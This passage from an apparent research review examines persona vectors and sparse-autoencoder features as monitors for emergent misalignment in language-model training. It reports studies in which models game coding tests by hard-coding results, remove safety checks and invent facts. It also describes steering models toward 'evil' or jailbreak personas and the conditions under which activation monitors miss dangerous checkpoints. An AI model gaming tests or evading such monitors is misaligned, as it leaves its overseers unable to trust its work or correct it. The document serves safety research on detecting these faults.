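The graded test gives only partial support for using persona vectors in training decisions, because it changed the prompts and kept the weights fixed, while training changes the weights. Anyone who read a system prompt telling the model to be evil could also predict trouble without the vector. The test is still useful for calibrating the persona vector in a case where the right answer is known.

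### Naming a trait or searching for one

To build a persona vector, a developer needs a description of the trait, a judge that can recognise it, and a model that will act it out when prompted. This takes modest computing power. Zeng's team estimated that an exhaustive sweep of layers and steering strengths takes around ten GPU-hours per trait.

The method can fail when a model refuses to express the trait. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in gpt-oss-20b's system prompt, the model refused to write any evil answers, so the pipeline had none to average. They instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant and transferred it to the original. A company that keeps a "helpful-only" version of its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could presumably do the same. But the method has the most trouble with models that have had the most thorough safety training, on the traits developers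 most want to track.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) method requires more. It needs an SAE for the particular model and layer, which Arditi and Chen trained on 500 million activations for each of their small models. Wang and colleagues also relied on misaligned models and suitable test prompts. Someone then has to interpret the results. When Vetter and colleagues examined the 200 features that rose most in each comparison, most had no obvious connection to alignment. They picked about 30 candidates per model by hand, and a fifth of these caused emergent misalignment when steered. Random picks from the same 200 almost never did, so selecting features by hand helped, but a developer could not easily repeat it at every checkpoint.

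In return, an SAE can find things that nobody thought to look for, such as OpenAI's sarcasm latents. Arditi and Chen, who co-wrote the persona vectors paper, found other examples in May 2025, when they applied SAEs to the same two open models after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They later dropped the project because OpenAI had done similar work. In Llama, one of the features that became more active responds to opposites and to "AntiGPT" jailbreaks. Another responds to requests for nonsense, which few people would think to monitor while training a medical chatbot. When that feature was amplified, the model's advice for making a quick buck began with folding a paper clip 17 times to create a rift in time.

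Developers can't use a persona vector to make this kind of discovery, because someone must name the trait first. They can test a longer list of traits. Zeng's team covered 53, and Lu and colleagues ran a closely related pipeline on 240, from "conscientious" to "flippant". A longer list makes an omission less likely, but a person or a language model still has to think of every trait on it in advance.

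A vector may cover only part of a trait, even one on the list. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) sorted the evil answers used to build its vectors by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, for pleasure, in revenge for a wounded ego, and in the service of an ideal. The last two were rare, so a vector built from these answers might respond less to a model that does harm because it believes it is in the right. The paper elicited evil in three ways, through a description of a character, a dialogue or a story. Each brought out different sides of the trait, but all three produced vectors that worked, raising the evil score by an average of 10 to 13 points out of 100.

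SAEs can also miss things, because they lose some information in reconstruction and can spread a single change in behaviour over many features. When Arditi and Chen removed ten misalignment-related features from each of their fine-tuned models, misaligned answers became much less common but did not disappear.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts, and that simpler methods often do better at acting on known ones. They point to a study of 113 classification tasks in which detectors built on SAE features did no better than those built directly on the activations. In another comparison, prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAEs at making a model express a given concept. Wang and colleagues' work fits this argument, even though they were studying a known behaviour and say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler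 techniques. They knew how the models misbehaved but used the SAE to help find out what had changed inside them.

The two approaches can also be combined. Arditi and Chen began with a subtraction much like the one that produces a persona vector, except that they subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. They then looked for the SAE features whose directions were most similar to the result. A developer could do the same when training moves a model's activations in a direction that matches none of the developer's persona vectors.

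## Whether the directions hold up in other models, and where they come from

A training team can use a persona direction only if it can find one in its own model and the direction keeps its meaning as training changes that model. Since the first results in 2025, researchers have looked for these directions in more than ten open models, and in checkpoints starting from the first fraction of a percent of pre-training. They have usually found them, but the directions differ from model to model, and some work much better than others.

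### Similar features in open models

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen repeated much of OpenAI's analysis on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using SAEs with 131,072 features. They steered with each of the 200 features closest in direction to the change that bad medical advice had caused in the activations. They then measured how much this raised the probability of the bad option in 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. One of the Llama features activates on "DAN" jailbreaks that tell the model to act evil, and when they steered with it and offered the model a wish, the output was a request for a nuclear meltdown.

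They also repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. Of the top 200 features, 145 in Llama and 158 in Qwen appeared in all three runs. These included all ten of the Llama features they had picked out as relevant to misalignment, but only five of the ten Qwen features.

The text used to train the SAE may matter too. In a small comparison on Llama, SAEs trained only on pre-training text yielded far fewer misalignment features than SAEs whose training text included chats. OpenAI found its toxic persona latent with an SAE trained only on pre-training text, but that SAE was 16 times as large and was trained on about 200 times as many tokens. A team with a smaller budget should probably include chats in the training text.

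Vetter and colleagues (August 2026) ran a broader test on four models, with 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in each of three subjects (medicine, law and security). They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so changes caused by the subject alone should cancel out. Each model answered the eight standard questions 30 times. The models fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35.00% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for those fine-tuned on good advice.

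They then steered the well-behaved models with their hand-picked features and took each feature's best result under OpenAI's 10% cap on incoherent answers.

| Model | Misaligned after bad advice (%) | Features that worked, of those tried | Strongest feature | Misaligned with that feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.42–35.00 | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.67–27.50 | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00 |
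| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.92–27.08 | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.74–26.67 | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25 |

The paper elsewhere gives lower fine-tuning maxima for Llama (22.92%) and Qwen (24.58%), and by those figures steering also produces more misalignment than fine-tuning in Llama. The comparison matters little, because the researchers could increase the steering strength until the answers started to become incoherent. A feature that produces 62% misalignment under steering may have contributed less than that during fine-tuning.

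Gemma 3's jailbreak feature, which responds to attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. The other models' strongest features are less alike. On one prompt, Gemma 2's top three produced a fantasy of being worshipped, a lecture on the proper roles of men and women, and a call to collective action. Most of the effective features involved the pursuit of power and control. A team working on a new model can therefore expect to find something of this kind, but will have to search for it rather than copy a feature from a published list.

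Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four effective Llama features and one of the five effective Qwen features. Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for those two models, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used different SAEs.

### A large shift doesn't mean a large effect

Vetter and colleagues ranked features by how much each one rose, and found no correlation between a feature's rank and its steering effect in any of the four models. Their candidates all came from the top 200, so the ranking may still help to narrow the field from more than 100,000 features.

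Features chosen by hand caused more misalignment than random ones. Steering with 50 random features from the same top 200 produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the hand-chosen features. The hand-chosen averages are low because most of those features had no effect. The paper reports no random baseline for Gemma 3, which showed the largest effect, at 62%. That result is unlikely to be a side effect of steering in general, because random features rarely caused misalignment in the other models.

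A feature can also rise for harmless reasons. Arditi and Chen were surprised to find that many of their misalignment features also rose after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though by less. They guess, with "extremely low confidence", that chat models suppress these features so strongly that any fine-tuning uncovers them a little. A developer who sees such a feature rise therefore needs to know how much it rises in an ordinary run. A matched run on good data would provide that baseline, but developers seldom have such a run outside an experiment.

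Features that strongly induce misalignment may be poor choices for repairing it. Subtracting Gemma 2's megalomania feature brought misalignment close to 1% in all three subjects, but subtracting the strongest misalignment-inducing features in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not work consistently across subjects. Adding back features whose activation had fallen worked well. Restoring a feature for the model's claims to be an assistant cut misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67% in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, and restoring a feature for safety warnings cut it from 20.74% to 2.50% in the Qwen model trained on the same subject. These results agree with OpenAI's finding about its assistant persona latent and strengthen the case for monitoring decreases in feature activation as well as increases. The models trained on bad security advice were the hardest to repair.

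### Whether one direction covers different kinds of bad data

If every kind of bad data pushed a model in the same direction, a developer could monitor that one direction. There is good evidence that similar datasets do this. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared three published versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Their activations had shifted in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

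All three datasets consist of advice. Li and colleagues included code and got a different result. They extracted directions from models that had already become misaligned and compared them across all layers. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, 0.18 between the financial and insecure-code directions, and −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions, which were therefore nearly perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the bad medical advice as code lowered the similarity with the original medical direction to 0.46.

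The mismatch also affected behaviour. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from the activations reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. A developer who removes a direction found in a different experiment could therefore make the model more misaligned.

This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that one latent rose across models trained on many kinds of wrong answer. A direction extracted from a misaligned model can pick up anything that distinguishes the model's bad answers, including the format of its training data. Persona vectors and OpenAI's latents come from a model without the bad fine-tuning, so they should be less prone to this problem. Li's experiments do not test whether they are, but they are a good reason to check any direction against more than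 one kind of bad data.

### Traits that resist extraction

Most of these studies cover a handful of traits. Zeng and colleagues (July 2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, covering general personality and the behaviour of therapists, primary-school teachers and AI agents. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was "steerable" if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. It was "intractable" if its score started low and barely rose, or if the extraction failed.

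In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, and the standard method produced no vector for one further trait, "evil". Moving the cut-offs by five points changed the label of at most ten traits per model. The two models differed most on general personality traits, of which 16 out of 19 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. The layer that worked best was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so a team can't take its layer from a paper about another model.

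Zeng's team took an "evil" vector from a less restricted variant of gpt-oss-20b and applied it to the original model, raising its evil score to 61.6 at its peak. Scores for individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44 points. Some answers were still refusals, in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards something harmful and then changed course. The result shows that a direction can transfer between closely related models, even when one of them won't otherwise display the trait.

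The audit has two gaps that matter for training. It included no random vectors for comparison, so some of the gains could come from any disturbance to the model. It also only steered traits upwards, so it didn't test whether the vectors can detect a trait fading. A developer would mainly want to know this for traits like "ethical" and "collaborative", which, like all nine agent traits, were natural in both models.

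### Persona vectors through pre-training

To find out when persona vectors form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (May 2026) extracted them at 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish these checkpoints. Models don't reliably follow instructions at this stage, so they had the model continue descriptions of an evil, sycophantic, rude or funny character called Alex. They then steered each checkpoint with the vectors extracted from it.

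The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. Before that, the model could not write coherent text in character, so it is unclear whether the directions existed earlier. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pre-training.

Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model, though later ones tended to have a larger effect. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training. That is well above the near-zero similarity expected of unrelated directions in a space this large, but too low for an old vector to measure changes along the current direction well. If activations moved 10 units along the current direction, their projection onto the early one would rise by only about 3. Most of the drift happened early, and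 neighbouring checkpoints had very similar vectors.

A repeat on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model, gave broadly the same results, except that "evil" vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished chat model. A team should therefore extract its vectors from the model it is about to train rather than rely on ones from much earlier.

Post-training changed how strongly OLMo responded to the vectors. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the rudeness vector's effect. The evil and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect at the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. The same amount of steering along a direction can therefore produce different amounts of bad behaviour at different stages, and a warning threshold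 set before preference training might be wrong after it.

These results support the view that models learn characters in pre-training and that post-training selects among them. Work on the Assistant Axis, the main direction along which models' roles vary, also supports this view. Anthropic reports that one end of this axis already corresponded to therapists, consultants and coaches before post-training.

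### A persona subspace that exists before the bad data

The OLMo study shows that the directions exist early, but not that harmful fine-tuning uses them. Nadaf tested whether it does in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by extracting the relevant structure before fine-tuning. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in activations had to come from the system prompt's description of the speaker.

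Nadaf reduced these differences to a subspace for each of four subjects, including sports and code. Each subspace contained every combination of four directions in a space with 5,120 dimensions. On a scale where 1 means that two subspaces coincide, two random subspaces of that size would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times as much.

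That multiple is less impressive because subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801. The shared persona subspace overlapped the shared style subspace by only 0.182, which is better evidence that Nadaf found something specific to personas.

The interventions are more persuasive. When the persona subspace was added to the original model's activations, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the strength of the addition, from 0.0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size produced none. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also removed the persona subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers, but this eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems more important for acquiring the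 behaviour than for displaying it afterwards, though removing it during generation may simply be a weaker intervention.

Removing the subspace during training also eliminated the narrow behaviour the data taught, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf can't tell whether the removal blocked misalignment in particular or the ability to represent any bad character. The study used only one model, which had already been post-trained, so it shows that the structure existed before training on the bad data but not that pre-training created it.

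### What web text activates the features

Vetter and colleagues looked for text that might have taught models these features. The four models' pre-training data is not public, so the researchers sampled one million web documents from an open collection, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly each of 23 misalignment features responded. The top documents included fan pages about villains, stories of domination and coercive control, and opinion posts on politics. Features for sarcasm and jailbreaks responded more to writing style than to topic. For some features, no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top documents.

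The researchers then tested whether such documents could cause misalignment. For three of the features, they turned human-written documents into training examples by having one model write a user prompt for each document and another clean up the formatting. Fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 of these pairs mostly damaged the models. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a Gemma 3 model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Llama's answers were incoherent at least 55% of the time in every run.

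Next, GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs, using the same documents only as inspiration. After training on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 was misaligned 10.42% of the time, with under 10% of its answers incoherent. The effect carried over to Gemma 2, which was misaligned 10.83% of the time after training on pairs made from documents chosen with Gemma 3's feature.

At the same learning rate, synthetic pairs based on randomly chosen documents produced less misalignment than pairs based on the selected documents (3.96% against 10.42% in Gemma 3, and 3.75% against 6.25% in Gemma 2). The researchers conclude that the content of the documents accounts for most of the effect. That is true of Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the random documents produced more than half as much misalignment as the selected ones.

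OpenAI had similar trouble causing misalignment with human-written data, so this pattern now appears across four models. The reason is unclear. Models might need the question-and-answer format, or text written by other models might be easier to learn from. Vetter's team suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role, and that synthetic data is an efficient way to specify that persona. They lacked the computing power for the most direct test, which would be to add or remove such documents during pre-training and see whether the features change.

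### Very large models and long reinforcement learning

The open models in these studies are mostly small. The largest is Llama 3.3 70B, one of three models in which Anthropic reports the same Assistant Axis. Insecure code causes misalignment most reliably in models larger than that. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code. Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned in both runs. Nobody has published a comparable search for persona directions in either model.

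Model diffing may be hard to use on some newer models, because it needs a misaligned version of the model to compare with. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models, found that the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible to emergent misalignment, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Newer models were not consistently safer across the whole set, however. A team whose model resists emergent misalignment may have to rely on persona vectors instead.

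Reinforcement learning is the larger gap in the evidence. Vetter, Arditi and Chen, Li and Nadaf all used supervised fine-tuning on modest datasets. The OLMo vectors held up through a reinforcement learning stage, but that stage did not push the model towards bad behaviour. The closest test comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, who studied cheating on coding tests instead of a persona. They built a detector from gpt-oss-20b's activations as it read examples that another model had written. They then applied it unchanged to a version of gpt-oss-20b that had learned to cheat over 360 steps of reinforcement learning. The detector separated cheating tokens from the rest almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

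The detector is more complex than a persona vector because it uses the activations of all the preceding tokens. A score based on the difference between average activations, which is how a persona vector is built, did worse on the same data. The training also changed only a small set of added weights, so it was a fairly mild test of whether a detector still works after a long training run.

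## Using the directions as an early warning during training

To use a direction as a monitor, a developer chooses it before training starts, along with a fixed set of prompts. At each checkpoint, the developer runs the prompts through the model, averages the activations at one layer, and compares the result with the same average from the starting model:

shift at checkpoint *k* = (*h̄*ₖ − *h̄*₀) · *d*

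Here *h̄*ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint *k*, *h̄*₀ is the average before training, and *d* is the direction, scaled to length one. With a sparse autoencoder, the developer compares the latent's average value instead. If the shift passes a threshold, the developer can pause the run or inspect the data and the model's answers more closely.

The main advantage of measuring the directions is that it takes less compute than a behavioural test. The model only has to process the prompts, whereas a behavioural test also requires the model to write answers and a second model to grade them. A developer could measure the directions at every checkpoint and run behavioural tests only on those that look suspicious.

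OpenAI suggested in June 2025 that its methods, which it called preliminary, could become a general-purpose "early warning system". Two months later, Anthropic proposed tracking persona vectors during training. Most of the evidence for both proposals came from comparing finished models.

### Evidence from finished models

Wang and colleagues separated aligned from misaligned versions of GPT-4o without error by averaging the activation of latent #10 over the 44 test prompts. With the best latents, a single prompt was enough to classify a model accurately. Prompts that tend to draw out misbehaviour worked better than unrelated instructions, so the choice of prompts matters even when nobody grades the answers.

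Wang and colleagues found the latent by looking for latents whose activation rose in nine misaligned models, then checked how well it identified misaligned models from the same set of experiments. A perfect score would be more impressive if they fixed the latent and the threshold first, then applied them to new training runs.

They also varied the share of bad examples in each 6,000-example dataset. With subtly wrong health advice, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad. With insecure code, even mild misalignment took 75%. In both cases, latent #10 had already risen substantially at 5%, or 300 bad examples. The sarcasm latents were less useful because some did not rise as the share of bad examples grew.

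A third result concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that altered or skipped the tests meant to check them, or hard-coded the expected results. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but latent #10 was more active in it than in a comparison model trained on honest answers. The latent was less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

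Anthropic's evidence covers more traits. Its researchers fine-tuned their two small open models on datasets they had built to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Some effects were unexpected. For instance, training on wrong answers to maths problems increased all three traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait.

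These results support using the directions as measuring instruments, but they provide much less evidence about timing. OpenAI trained a separate model on each data mixture and measured it at the end of the run, so the experiment shows that latent #10 responds to a smaller proportion of bad data than the behavioural test does. It doesn't show that the latent rises early enough within a single run for a developer to stop training in time, for example at step 20 when behaviour changes at step 60.

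Wang and colleagues tracked the latents over time during the reverse process, retraining a misaligned model on good data. The activation of latent #10 broadly fell along with the misalignment. But when they retrained the insecure-code model on good health advice, the activation stayed above its original level even though misaligned answers had almost disappeared. A monitor based on this latent would have kept flagging a problem, and it is hard to say whether that would have been a false alarm.

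### Whether the behavioural test was too weak

Latent #10 seems to give an early warning in the mixture experiment because the behavioural test detected no misalignment at 5%, but a better test might have detected some. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

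They then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Some misalignment still appeared at 5%. A second dataset, in which only the fish recipes were poisonous, showed a similar pattern. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip.

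OpenAI's 5% models may therefore have been misaligned already, in contexts the 44 prompts didn't cover. In that case, latent #10 was detecting existing misbehaviour the test had missed. The two experiments differ in that OpenAI diluted its insecure code with secure code rather than chat. To find out, someone would have to measure the latent and try code-like prompts on the same model.

Even then, the latent would have an advantage. It rose on ordinary prompts that the model was answering acceptably, while Dubiński's team had to know which feature of the training data to imitate. A developer can guess the right feature when there is one suspicious dataset, but would need a very long list of guesses when the data comes from hundreds of sources.

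In the reward-hacking case, Wang and colleagues suspected subtler faults and found them with better behavioural tests. The cheating GPT-4o was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed, to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its task, and to invent facts about events it could not know of. These results were more informative than the rise in latent #10, which did not show what was wrong. Steering the original model with latent #10 made it more likely to remove safety checks and invent facts, but not to answer confidently without the tools it needed.

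*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that a low overall misalignment rate can hide large changes in individual behaviours. In OpenAI's code mixtures, a narrow test for security holes rose above its baseline before the broader measures did. Such a test is an obvious choice for a coding model and needs no access to activations.

Schreiber and Goldstein test only the behaviour of checkpoints and stop training before misalignment appears. They recommend that companies selling fine-tuning services let customers evaluate checkpoints in the same way. In their runs on medical data, this method gave a stopping point at step 4 or earlier for 11 of the 12 models and no safe stopping point for the other, so there may be little time to give a warning.

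### A test on checkpoints

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, to fine-tune four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten steps they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured its shift along seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They divided each shift by the typical size of the model's activations before training, because that size varied about 80-fold between models.

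A statistical model then predicted the misalignment rate from the seven shifts. The researchers fitted it on 48 runs, using insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths and a mostly harmless mixture. They tested it on 36 runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle professional misinformation and number sequences. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scoreable answers to 72 of Betley's questions were misaligned.

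For comparison, they built monitors from other measurements, including a persona vector for "evil" made with Anthropic's method. The table shows the share of dangerous checkpoints each monitor missed and the share of safe checkpoints it flagged.

| Measurement | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| "Evil" persona vector, more sensitive version | 3.7 | 25.5 |
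| "Evil" persona vector, less sensitive version | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| Size of the shift, ignoring direction | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 256 latents | 31.8 | 19.9 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |

The persona vector is informative, but a single trait gave too many false alarms or missed too many dangerous checkpoints. The advantage of using the seven traits comes at least partly from which traits they are, since seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints and seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as using all seven. The sparse autoencoder's poor result is weak evidence about OpenAI's approach, because OpenAI's autoencoder has 2.1 million latents.

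The monitor was disappointing as an early warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the dangerous behaviour in 16, earlier in four and later in four. The median lead time was zero steps, and the longest was 20 steps, or two checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

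This result was likely by design, because the monitor was fitted to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. An accurate monitor should therefore cross 6% when the actual rate does. A monitor fitted to predict behaviour several checkpoints ahead might give more notice. Still, these results do not reproduce the large gap that OpenAI found between the latent and the behavioural score.

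### Thresholds and false alarms

A threshold that misses fewer bad runs also interrupts more good ones, and the right balance depends on how common bad runs are. In the test above, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous. Suppose that in a developer's ordinary work only one in 100 is. Among 10,000 checkpoints, the more sensitive persona vector would catch about 96 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 2,500 safe ones, or about 26 false alarms for every real one. The seven-trait monitor would raise about two false alarms for every real one.

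Even the 2% false-alarm rate is based on limited evidence. Encouragingly, all five of the seven-trait monitor's false alarms came in runs that later turned dangerous. But the only test runs that stayed safe throughout were the 12 on number sequences, and these barely changed the models' activations, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change them a good deal.

Nghiem and colleagues checked this with pairs of training runs that used the same prompts about extreme sports, one with reckless responses and the other with safety-conscious ones. In Llama, the safe data produced a shift 72% as large as the one from the dangerous data. The seven-trait monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 0.9% of safe ones, because it uses the pattern across traits as well as the size of the shift.

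Longer runs caused more false alarms. The researchers trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions. An alarm based only on movement along the main axis of change flagged about 69% of these checkpoints, although misalignment never reached 6%. The researchers then gave the monitor the current training step and included a long, harmless run in its calibration. This reduced the false alarm rate to zero in three models and 2.8% in Gemma. However, one seven-trait version with the same adjustment flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints, so the best monitor for short runs was not the best for long ones.

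OpenAI reported no false-alarm rate for latent #10 on ordinary training runs. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's short fine-tuning runs on human-written maths, code and general answers, where the latent's activation stayed fairly low, which suggests false alarms may be uncommon. However, those runs also produced garbled, sometimes misaligned answers, and the latent's activation gave little indication of them.

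Developers can choose the threshold in several ways. Nghiem and colleagues used runs whose misalignment they had measured, and picked 6% partly because 5% would have nearly doubled the share of dangerous checkpoints missed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instead sets the threshold of an activation-based detector so that it wrongly flags 5% of harmless validation examples. This requires an estimate of normal variation, and the developer can expect about 50 false flags in every 1,000 honest responses. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) calibrates its detector on two models, one trained entirely on harmless data and one entirely on cheating, then applies it to models trained on mixtures.

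Calibrating on known bad runs requires the developer to have such runs. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld both the harmful advice and the reckless sports data from calibration, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. For three of the four models, it missed all of them. Those models had almost no dangerous checkpoints left in their calibration data, so the statistical model had very few examples of danger to learn from.

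Thresholds are also fragile. In each of these cases, the researchers changed one thing and kept the old threshold:

- Rewording the prompts used to extract the directions raised the share of dangerous checkpoints missed from 1.8% to 8.8%.
- Training all the weights, as opposed to LoRA's small added set, raised it to about 22%. The shift levelled off within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA.
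- Moving the monitor to Qwen 14B raised it to 100%. Recalibrating on that model brought it down to 16.4%. The same transfer to Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, missed nothing.
- Starting from a model that was already misaligned also raised it to 100%, and recalibration did not produce a reliable monitor.

In the first two cases, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, so the direction kept its meaning and only the cut-off was out of date. The last case is more worrying, because a monitor that measures change from the starting model depends on that model being sound. A developer would probably need to recalibrate the monitor at each stage of production training, as the results of Moskvoretskii and colleagues also suggest.

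### Monitoring reinforcement learning

Nghiem's team tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning as an open question. Ustaomeroglu and Qu come closest to answering it. They built a cheating detector before reinforcement learning began, then ran it on 553 responses from the trained model. It flagged every response that broke the rules and 14 that the rule-based checker had labelled honest. A judge model found passages related to cheating in ten of those 14. One response expressed a decision to cheat but ran out of space before the model submitted any code.

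This is a strong result for a detector that had never seen an example from the model it was monitoring. It flags individual responses in which the model is cheating, whereas the monitors OpenAI and Anthropic proposed use persona directions, which are supposed to reveal a change of character on unrelated prompts. The published test compares the model before training with the model after 360 steps, so it doesn't show how early the detector would have flagged the cheating.

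The researchers knew which failure to expect, so they built the detector from examples of cheating, of considering a cheat and rejecting it, and of honest work, all on the same kind of coding task. A developer can prepare in this way for reward hacking, sycophancy and other familiar faults, but needs a different method for unfamiliar ones.

### Problems that nobody has named

Emergent misalignment was a surprise, so a developer in 2024 would have had little reason to monitor a coding run for malice. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by ranking latents by how much their activation rose, using only the training examples. The toxic persona latent and the main sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100.

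However, that ranking averaged the changes over nine datasets that the researchers had chosen because they were bad. A single production dataset with a few hundred bad examples among many thousands of good ones would change plenty of other latents too, most of them for legitimate reasons.

Finding out which latents matter still requires a known fault to test for. Wang and colleagues found two more latents in a second search on their reward-hacking model, but only after they had thought to test for deception and for sabotaging oversight. One latent is for characters who deceive others, and the other is for descriptions of crimes. Steering the original GPT-4o with either latent made it worse on all three of their tests for subtler faults.

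## Flagging harmful training data before it is used

A monitor can react only once training has started to change the model. To screen data before training, Anthropic uses a score called the projection difference, which estimates how far an example would push the model along a persona vector.

### How projection difference works

To score a training prompt and its target response, the developer:

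1. gives the prompt to the model as it stands before fine-tuning, and has it write its own response;
2. runs the model over both the target response and its own response, and averages the activations at one layer across each response's tokens;
3. projects both averages onto the persona vector;
4. subtracts the projection of the model's own response from the projection of the target.

For a prompt *x*, a target response *y* and the model's own response *y*′, this is

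projection difference = (*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)) · *v*

where *a* is the average activation over a response and *v* is the persona vector, scaled to length one. The average over all examples is the dataset's score.

Suppose again that activations have two numbers and that the "evil" vector is (0.6, 0.8). A small dataset has three examples:

| Example | Target: activation and projection | Own response: activation and projection | Difference |
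|---|---|---|---|
| A medical question with harmful advice as the target | (3, 4), 5.0 | (1, 1), 1.4 | 3.6 |
| A request for a villain's speech with a menacing speech as the target | (5, 5), 7.0 | (4, 5), 6.4 | 0.6 |
| A complaint about a neighbour with a conciliatory reply as the target | (2, 0), 1.2 | (0, 3), 2.4 | −1.2 |

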